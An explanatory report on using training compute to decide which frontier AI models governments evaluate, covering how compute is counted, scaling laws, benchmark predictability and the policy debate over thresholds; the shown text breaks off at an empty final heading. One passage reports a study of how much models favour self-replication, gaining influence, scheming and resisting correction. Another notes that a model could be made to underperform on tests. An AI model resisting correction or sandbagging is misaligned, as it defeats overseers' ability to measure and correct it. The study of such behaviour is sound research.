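# Training compute as a guide to which frontier AI models to evaluate, and what it misses

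## Why evaluators must choose, and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since late 2023, governments have singled out models above a set amount of training compute for closer attention, first in a White House executive order and then in the European Union's AI Act. The rationale is that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws, and that new dangers will probably appear first in the most capable models.

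Evaluators have to choose which models to test because they cannot examine every one closely. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, specialists try to find out whether a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. They need more than the public version, because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses to answer. Developers therefore often give government testers a version with its safeguards reduced or removed.

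The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main body for such testing. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It did not report how much the evaluations cost or how long they took.

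The supply of models is much larger. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models for 2025 alone. "Notable" is a narrow category, limited to models that advance the state of the art, draw more than a thousand citations, are widely used or have historical importance. The comparison with CAISI's 40 is loose, because CAISI's figure covers its whole existence and many notable models have no plausible route to serious harm. But the number of models trained with the most compute is growing too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models above 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, will have been released by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306.

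So someone has to pick, and has to do it before seeing the test results that would show which models most needed testing.

### What the total includes

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. In pre-training, the main run, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. In post-training, which follows, developers may fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software makes rewarded behavior more likely. Once people start using the model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The operations it performs to produce answers are called inference compute and do not count as training.

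Pre-training has usually taken most of a model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, and treats this as a sign that the balance may be shifting. The study also gives a much smaller example, from Tülu 405B, a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. One of its post-training stages, which taught the model to favour the better of two answers, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model. A stage that small makes no noticeable difference to the total, whatever its effect on the model's behaviour.

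### Two ways to count

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. An Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI training, peaks at close to 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit number format. At that speed, one chip would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

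The parameter method needs only the size of the model and the amount of data. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes a pass backwards through the model, at about twice the cost of the forward pass, so four operations more. The total is six per parameter per token:

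C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer runs through the same data twice, D doubles.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should include only those active for that token. The formula leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. For most models this omission matters little. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 operations respectively, a gap of about 6%.

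The hardware method starts from the machines:

C = chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. They spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes of a research organisation that keeps a large public database of AI models, works the example of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, a chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, and a day has 86,400 seconds:

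2,500 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 86,400 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

Each method can be used to check the other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, that cluster performs about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so it would take about 67 days to perform the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that the parameter method gives. This is plausible because large runs usually last two to four months. More generally, Erben and colleagues report that the methods agree to within a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses.

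The preferred formula depends on who is counting. Epoch AI uses parameters and data where it can, because an outsider who starts from hardware must usually assume a utilisation rate. Erben and colleagues favour hardware records for regulators, because those records reveal less about a company's design and capture all the work the chips did, whatever the training technique. They would also have developers report both figures, and would treat a gap of more than tenfold as a sign of misreporting. Neither formula settles whether to count operations such as abandoned trial runs or the training of a second model that supplies data. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that narrow counting lets developers report misleadingly low figures.

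### Who knows the number

A developer can estimate a model's training compute well before training starts. Erben and colleagues sketch a timeline in which a company planning its infrastructure has an approximate parameter count and a ceiling on available compute three to twelve months before training. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before the start refine the estimate. In the last days or weeks, the chips are committed and the configuration is final, so the company can state the total with high confidence. These lead times are rough because they rest on limited public information and informal conversations with people at AI companies. Training itself takes another two to six months, so a regulator who hears from the developer when it commits the chips has that long to prepare before there is a finished model to test.

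Everyone else has to estimate training compute, and this has become harder. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. Those are the inputs to both formulas. Its *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training compute.

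When the inputs are missing, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI tested this method on models with known compute that it had left out of the fit. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure.

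The approach assumes the link between compute and performance that a selection rule relies on, so Epoch AI tells researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of that link, and it does not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also reflect heavy use of inference compute.

A few entries from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP illustrate how uneven the evidence is.

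| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameter count and dataset size |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Second-hand reports of hardware and training time |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Inference from the likely scale of other Claude models |
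| o3 (OpenAI) | No figure | Capability, and the hardware OpenAI had available |

The list has 33 models. Epoch AI marked its estimates for nine of them as high-precision, and none of the nine came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It gave no number for eight others. Epoch AI believed another 22 models, not on the list, were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule them out.

Epoch AI also gives error ranges for the entries in its database. It expects a "confident" figure to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31, each with 90% confidence. These margins are wide for applying a compute threshold. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a tenfold error equals about a year and a half of growth.

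The evidence is even weaker for the closed frontier models of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was trained with about 10^27 FLOP. It uses the hardware method but assumes nearly every input: a 300-megawatt cluster, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% utilisation in an 8-bit number format. These inputs give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If Anthropic used a 16-bit format instead, the same H100s would have run at half the speed and the estimate would halve. The estimate is a reasonable guess at the order of magnitude, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model falls just above or just below a legal limit.

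### Two ways to choose wrongly

Anyone who selects models by a stand-in for danger will make two kinds of mistakes. These are missed models, which warranted evaluation but were not selected (false negatives), and unneeded evaluations, in which testers spend time on models that pose no special danger (false positives). *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late 2024 opinion piece in the AI news publication Transformer, defends compute as a filter but concedes that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that the filter would miss, and that many large models may pose none of the risks in question.

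Lowering the compute threshold catches some risky models that a higher one would miss, but most of the models it adds will probably be harmless. Raising it avoids some unneeded evaluations but misses more risky models. The tradeoff is worse when the number of testers is fixed, because each unneeded evaluation either takes testers away from other work or makes the test of each model shallower.

Some of these mistakes come from bad counting. If a model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25, an outsider whose estimate may be off by a factor of 10 could put the model on either side, anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26. Regulators who get the figure from the developer can avoid most of this error, provided the developer is honest and everyone counts the same operations. Even with perfect counting, a compute threshold would still miss a small model that is good at something dangerous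 and include a huge one that is not.

The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. Testers who find nothing worrying in a model have a record of it, and Erben and colleagues suggest that a run of such results is a reason to raise the threshold. A missed model leaves no test record, and its danger may be discovered only when someone misuses it or an outside researcher happens to examine it. An agency that adjusts its threshold using only its own test results will therefore tend to raise it, whether or not it has missed dangerous models.

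## What scaling laws predict before a model is tested

An agency that selects models by training compute assumes that more compute lowers a model's error at predicting text, that lower error raises its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and that higher scores go with abilities someone could use to do serious harm. There is very good evidence for the first assumption but little for the third.

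### From compute to loss

Training reduces a model's error, which researchers call the loss. During pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than a hesitant one. A model with an average loss of 1.94 gives the right token a geometric mean probability of about 14%.

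Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as models grow. They trained Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Where they used compute efficiently, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. In a power law, each tenfold increase in C multiplies L by the same factor. That factor is 10^−0.050 here, or about 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The improvement is slow but very regular, and the relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

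Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's shape had little effect on its loss. When they kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few percent. This is the most useful part of the result for a regulator, because someone who knows the compute can make a fair guess at the loss without seeing the design.

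The guess also depends on how the developer splits the compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each batch changes the parameters and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all their runs and treated losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A run stopped before its learning rate has come down does worse than one planned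 to end at that point, so the method understated what shorter runs could achieve.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with a formula that keeps size and data apart:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before.
- E is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
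- A / N^a is the loss that comes from the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and a sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B / D^b is the loss that comes from limited training data, with B and b playing the same roles.

Their published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the example used earlier for counting compute, the formula gives:

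1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Now give the developer ten times the compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, an even split multiplies both N and D by the square root of ten, about 3.16, which makes 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The extra compute lowered the loss by less than 4% and raised the typical probability the model gives the right token from about 14.4% to 15.5%. The change is larger as a share of the loss that training can remove. The smaller model's loss was about 0.25 above the floor that training cannot get below, and the extra compute removed nearly 30% of that gap.

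The original constants needed correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to 240 data points, which they recovered from the positions and colours of the dots in one of Hoffmann and colleagues' charts. They found that the original team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset, and that the team's fitting software had stopped too early. The new values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. With the unrounded versions of these values, ten times the compute lowers the predicted loss in the worked example from 1.97 to 1.92. This drop of 0.053 is about a quarter smaller than the 0.072 implied by the original constants.

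Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of thumb, about 20 training tokens per parameter, has proved more reliable than the constants they fitted, and the corrected fit supports it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the ratio stays near 20 under every interpretation of them. It also cites work that attributes part of the difference between the 2020 and 2022 laws to whether researchers counted the parameters that turn tokens into numbers.

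Developers do not always follow the rule, which weakens the link between compute and loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ratio for several well-known models and stresses that 20 to 1 is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a small model trained for much longer, because it costs less to run. The table applies the formula to three of the listed models, which all used roughly the same compute.

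| Size and data | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss, original constants | Predicted loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens (Gopher) | about 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens (Llama 3 8B) | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1.95 | 2.02 |

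These losses are calculated from the formula, which doesn't account for differences in the developers' training text. The Llama row is the least reliable, since 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the most data in the runs behind the formula. Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher is between half and four-fifths of the improvement the formula predicts from ten times the compute, depending on the constants. With the corrected constants, the model with the most compute in the table has the highest loss. For a given method and dataset, training compute determines the lowest loss a developer could have reached, but the model it built may have a noticeably higher one. Methods also improve from year to year, lowering the loss achievable with a given amount of compute, so comparing models by compute works best when they are about the same age.

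The laws also have to be extrapolated far beyond the runs used to fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 3,000 times higher. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, tested how well the formula extrapolates. It matched the original data closely when they fitted it to all the runs. When they fitted it only to runs that used less compute and predicted runs with up to 50 times more, the predictions were worse, and in further tests they worsened as the gap grew. Li and Maddison's own formula did better when predicting runs with up to 1,000 times more compute, but their largest run used only 6 × 10^19 FLOP.

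A rough estimate of loss is enough to tell which of two models is stronger. Erben and colleagues reproduce an Epoch AI chart of 231 language models on which larger training runs reach clearly lower losses. The pattern therefore holds outside the kind of controlled experiment that produced the scaling-law formulas. For models of very different scale, inferring loss from compute is about as secure as any inference in this field.

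### From loss to test scores

Scaling laws predict loss, but evaluators want to know what a model can do, because a low loss is not dangerous in itself. The nearest widely available measure of what a model can do is a benchmark score, and a small difference in loss can accompany a visible difference in scores. In Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That was more than seven percentage points above Gopher, although the scaling formula puts their losses only 0.03 to 0.06 apart.

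Training compute predicts a model's average score across many tests better than its score on any one test. Erben and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 analysis by Owen and later work, conclude that compute correlates weakly with performance across many tasks taken together. They find this correlation strong enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, but they don't consider compute a reliable guide to any one task. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from benchmark scores have a modest average error, which suggests that overall scores and compute are fairly closely related for conventional models, though not closely enough to show which side of a sharp cutoff a model near it falls on.

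The trouble with single tests has a mechanical explanation. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to score on a range of multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of open models with no more than 13 billion parameters. The calculation runs as follows:

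1. The model gives the correct answer some probability, out of everything it might write next.
2. The evaluator discards everything except the options on offer and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The evaluator gives the model a point if the correct option has the highest probability, and nothing otherwise.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely each of these quantities tracked compute on individual questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability in step 1 had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% after step 2 and fell further after step 3.

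Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from scaling laws because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the most tempting wrong option 1%, while a larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The probability of the correct answer has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the larger model gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, which can't be worked out from the loss on the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probabilities, but it did not restore the lost correlation between scores and compute because it still depends on the wrong options.

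The format of a test also affects how well scale predicts the results. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and tested them on MMLU in several formats. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variance in the models' loss on the answers. When the model had to produce the text of the answer without seeing labelled options, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell from 82.0% to 57.7%. In a mixed format, which showed the options and scored the letter and text together, scale explained 61% and the best accuracy was 81.3%. The models and questions were the same throughout, so part of what looks like unpredictable ability is an effect of the test format.

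With the mixed format, Held and colleagues could forecast accuracy in two stages. They fitted one curve from compute to the loss on the exam's answers, using their own models, and a second curve from that loss to accuracy. The second curve also held for OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, models from other developers that they had left out of the fit. For this second stage they could use an observational approach, which they credit to Ruan and colleagues (2024), in which the researcher fits the curve to existing models instead of training a new series. This makes the method affordable for outsiders, who could also use it to sort finished models by capability. It is less useful for a model that does not exist yet, because the outsider must still predict loss on the particular test from compute. Held and colleagues fitted that curve to models trained with a single recipe, and it may not hold for a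 company that uses a different one.

### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Safety researchers worry most about abilities they could not have predicted from trends. In 2022, several groups, including Wei and colleagues, reported "emergent" abilities, where scores changed with scale in ways nobody could predict from smaller models. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, later researchers argued that such jumps can result from the choice of metric or from too few test questions.

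Simple arithmetic reproduces both effects. If a task's answer is a ten-digit number and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 in larger models, the share of fully correct answers goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. On a chart of whole answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly, even though accuracy per digit rose steadily. Low success rates are also hard to detect with few questions. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will usually score zero on a 100-question test, and the evaluator will record no ability.

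Held and colleagues found that performance on MMLU, which researchers had cited as a case of emergence, improves smoothly with scale when the test has a suitable format. But Du and colleagues (2024), whose result Schaeffer and colleagues also summarise, claim that performance becomes predictable only after the pre-training loss falls below a certain value. If they are right, a developer's small trial runs may provide no information about an ability that the full-sized model will have.

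Even if emergence is an artefact of the metric, a sharp rise in complete successes is a real change in what a model's user can do. Someone who wants to break into a computer network needs every step of the attack to work, just as a ten-digit answer needs every digit to be correct. If the model improves smoothly at the single steps, as the artefact argument suggests, an evaluator who measures them has a chance of seeing the rise coming. An evaluator cannot tell from training compute alone how many steps a task has or how reliable the model is at each of them.

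### Uneven gains

An overall trend can also hide large differences between subjects. The main purpose of Held and colleagues' 255 models was to measure these differences. They compare the error on one kind of text with the error on a reference kind and fit a power law to the ratio:

G = g × C^d

G is the ratio of the two errors, C is training compute and g is a constant that reflects the initial gap. As compute grows, the weaker area catches up if the exponent d is negative and falls further behind, even while it improves, if d is positive.

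Differences in loss between academic subjects mostly shrank as training compute increased. Models trained on openly licensed text had 29% higher loss on humanities questions than on science and engineering questions at 10^18 FLOP, but the gap was within 5% at 10^20 FLOP. For models trained on filtered web pages, the gap shrank more slowly, from 21% to 12%.

As training compute grew, the models improved on all the varieties of English tested, but at different rates. Relative to American English, Canadian English gained between 0.3% and 0.5% for each tenfold increase in compute, while Nigerian English lost between 0.3% and 0.8% and Sri Lankan English between 0.5% and 0.9%. Across ten national collections of text, the rate of relative improvement correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country when linguists gathered the texts, a rough proxy for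 how much of each variety the training data contained.

How a developer divides compute between model size and data can also change a model's relative strengths. When Held and colleagues enlarged the model and held the data fixed, its relative performance on the national varieties shifted. When they added data to a model of fixed size, performance improved on all the varieties and the gaps between them did not change. Two models with equal training compute may therefore differ in their relative strengths as well as in overall performance.

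Hoffmann and colleagues' results show a similar pattern at a larger scale. Chinchilla had a lower error than Gopher on each of 19 collections of text, by margins ranging from about 3% on mathematics problems to about 16% on old books. An evaluator who cares about virology or software exploits has no reason to assume that the improvement in her subject is average. If the pattern for English varieties carries over, the rate of progress in such a subject depends partly on how much relevant text the developer collected, which the FLOP count does not show.

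### From test scores to dangerous abilities

The last inference, from good test scores to the ability to do harm, is the one regulators care about, and Erben and colleagues call the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood". To measure it directly, a researcher would have to remove the safeguards from many models that differ in compute and general ability, then give them all the same dangerous task, with the same tools and the same effort to get their best performance. None of the scaling studies discussed above did this. They measured text prediction, performance on mostly exam questions, and the performance of small models.

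Held and colleagues studied what they call AI risk behaviours in models trained with different amounts of compute. They took 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had written with the help of language models, grouped them under headings such as self-improvement, self-replication and scheming, and measured how much probability each model gave to the risky answer. Models trained with more compute gave more probability to answers in favour of improving themselves, copying themselves and gaining influence. The probability of answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. Among models trained on one of the three training sets, the probability of answers that resist correction fell by 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

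The study shows that different risks can move in different directions as compute grows, which is a reason to doubt that one number could track them all. It did not measure harmful skill, however, so it is not a scaling law for danger. A model's endorsement of the sentence "I would copy myself to another server" does not show whether it could do so. The models had also only been pre-trained, and the largest was trained with a hundred-thousandth of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

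There is still reason to expect some connection between general ability and dangerous capabilities. Planning an attack or making a pathogen draws on reading, technical knowledge and the ability to fix mistakes, and a model that is bad at all of these on exams is unlikely to be good at them in a laboratory. General ability looks more like a necessary condition than a sufficient one. This supports the view that very weak models are mostly safe to skip, but it is much less useful for identifying which strong models are dangerous.

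### How much a difference in compute reveals

Predicting a dangerous ability from compute takes several steps, and errors accumulate across them even when each step is fairly reliable. As an illustration, let compute have a correlation of 0.95 with loss, loss 0.9 with overall test scores, and test scores 0.7 with some dangerous ability (ignoring minus signs, since a lower loss is better). If the relations are linear and each quantity depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, the correlations multiply. Compute then has a correlation of about 0.6 with the dangerous ability and explains about 36% of the variation in it. The real figures are unknown, and the link between test scores and the dangerous ability, the weakest in this example, also has the least evidence behind it.

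Under the loss formula, doubling the compute, with an even split between size and data, lowers the predicted loss of the 70-billion-parameter model by about 0.02. Gopher's uneven split raised its loss by 0.03 to 0.06. One ordinary design decision can therefore outweigh a twofold difference in compute, which is also smaller than the usual error when outsiders estimate the compute of a closed model. A tenfold difference is harder to outweigh, at least between models built at about the same time with similar methods.

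If an agency hears of two new models, one trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and the other with 2 × 10^26, it has good reason to expect the second to be stronger in general and to test it first. If the figures are 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25, it has very little basis for predicting which is stronger. In both cases, the agency will have to test the models to find out whether they could help someone make a pathogen, because it can't tell that from training compute.

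## The argument for compute as a first filter, and three ways to draw the line

People who defend compute thresholds see training compute as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, at a stage when regulators have little other information. Compute is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous, and they mostly agree. Heim and Koessler (2024) make the case for compute in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. They argue that compute tracks both a model's capability and how much money its developer has, that it is easy to measure, that developers know it before training ends, that outsiders can check it, and that developers can't cut it without losing capability. Many of the objections come from *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Sara Hooker was then head of Cohere For AI, the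 research lab of the AI developer Cohere.

### Compute tracks capability, roughly

The case for compute depends on three links: more compute lowers a model's loss, lower loss makes it more capable, and greater capability makes it riskier. Heim and Koessler don't claim that any of these links is tight, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". They expect more capable models to be riskier both because criminals can do more with them and because more people will rely on them, so each failure will do more harm. But more capable models also fail less often, and Heim and Koessler know of no data showing which effect is larger.

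Hooker objects that the link between compute and performance is loose and changing fast. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Small models now often beat much larger ones. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hooker compares models by parameter count, and a small model such as Llama 3 8B can be trained with more compute than a much larger one. Her examples also tend to compare a newer small model with an older large one, so they don't show that compute is a poor guide for models built at about the same time.

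Hooker also points out that two models with equal compute can pose different risks if only one developer trained its model to refuse harmful requests. This difference matters less for deciding which models to test than for deciding who may release a model, because testers want to know what a model can do without its safeguards.

Her objection to the choice of numbers is harder to answer. Nobody can predict which abilities will appear at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and she finds no justification for either figure in the policies that use them. Heim and Koessler accept the uncertainty, treat the threshold as a precaution, and set its level relative to the frontier. In mid-2024, a threshold of 10^26 covered only models beyond the existing frontier, whose abilities were hardest to predict. A threshold of 10^25 also covered the frontier models of the day, and one of 10^24 added a wide safety margin but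 would have required many unneeded evaluations. This is a reasonable way to pick a number, but the number reflects the frontier in the year it was chosen.

Hooker expects such thresholds to become outdated. Fixed cut-offs work for birth weight or blood alcohol, she argues, because those quantities behave much the same from one decade to the next, whereas the relation between compute and performance changes quickly. Heim and Koessler agree that regulators will have to update their thresholds, but they show that it is unclear whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they produce more capability from a given amount of compute. Improvements in society's defences and evidence that the selected models are harmless are reasons to raise it.

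### Compute is cheap to count and known early

A developer can calculate its training compute as a single number from figures it already has. Hooker objects that this number isn't well defined. Erben and colleagues illustrate the problem with a developer that trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and joins them into a mixture-of-experts model. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

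Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method matters little when the compute of leading models grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a 6% gap between two formulas, but not for a tenfold gap between two definitions. They would count only pre-training, arguing that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, proposed counting all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, including in post-training.

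A stronger argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before a training run starts, whereas a regulator can't use test scores or numbers of users to pick models that don't exist yet. An early estimate also lets the developer take precautions during training, such as better protection against theft of the model. Erben and colleagues note that compute accumulates without a clear start or end in continuous training, so this advantage shrinks if companies move to it.

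### Outsiders can check it, and evasion has a cost

A cloud company that rents out chips knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the customer's data or model design. Hooker grants that this could make a compute threshold easier to administer, since a few providers host most of the work. But she doubts anyone could trace a training run spread over many owners' machines.

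Erben and colleagues say regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, protect whistleblowers, and investigate models that score too well for their declared compute. They conclude that comprehensive verification probably isn't feasible without new laws or international agreements. Most outsiders still have to guess how much compute a model used, so this premise describes a system that governments could build but don't yet have.

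Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold ends up with a weaker model, if its design and training method stay the same. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to cheat, because a developer could make its model do badly on the test without reducing its real abilities.

Hooker describes several ways around a compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, or improve a model after training. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler reply that better methods are ordinary progress, not evasion. That may be true of the developer's motives, but an evaluator misses the model either way. As methods improve, developers can more easily cut compute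 without losing capability.

### It tracks what the developer can afford

The last premise is that a compute threshold is fair to small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments. These figures are optimistic because they assume that an H100 costs $1.80 an hour and imply that the chips run at about 70% of their peak speed. At 40%, the smaller run would cost about $12.5 million. At either cost, most universities and start-ups would fall below a 10^25 FLOP threshold.

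A fixed threshold will gradually reach smaller developers as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of a given size costs a tenth as much after seven years.

### What follows from the premises

Heim and Koessler want compute to determine which models get scrutiny but, with few exceptions, not which safeguards those models need. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light, reversible duties, such as notifying the government and testing the model. A developer may have to take some precautions before the results are in, but it should be able to drop them if the tests find no problems. They compare this to US environmental rules, under which a full risk assessment takes place only after a contaminant's concentration passes a screening level.

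*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) covers the decisions that follow the compute filter. It recommends basing most of them on capability thresholds, which state what a model would have to be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. Risk thresholds, which state how much likelihood of harm is acceptable, should help set the capability thresholds. US aviation rules, for example, have a risk threshold of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything on their own.

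Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a company with a stake in the outcome, warns that compute thresholds could draw people and money away from addressing the harms of models already in use. Heim and Koessler answer that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. Rules about hiring, for instance, should apply to a biased hiring tool regardless of the size of the model behind it.

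Because the conclusion is this modest, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Hooker would keep compute as one part of an index that also includes test results, and would have regulators examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year. Her index would probably rank finished models better than compute does, but nobody could calculate it before a model exists. The two sides still disagree about whether compute alone is good enough as a first filter.

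### How good a first cut has to be

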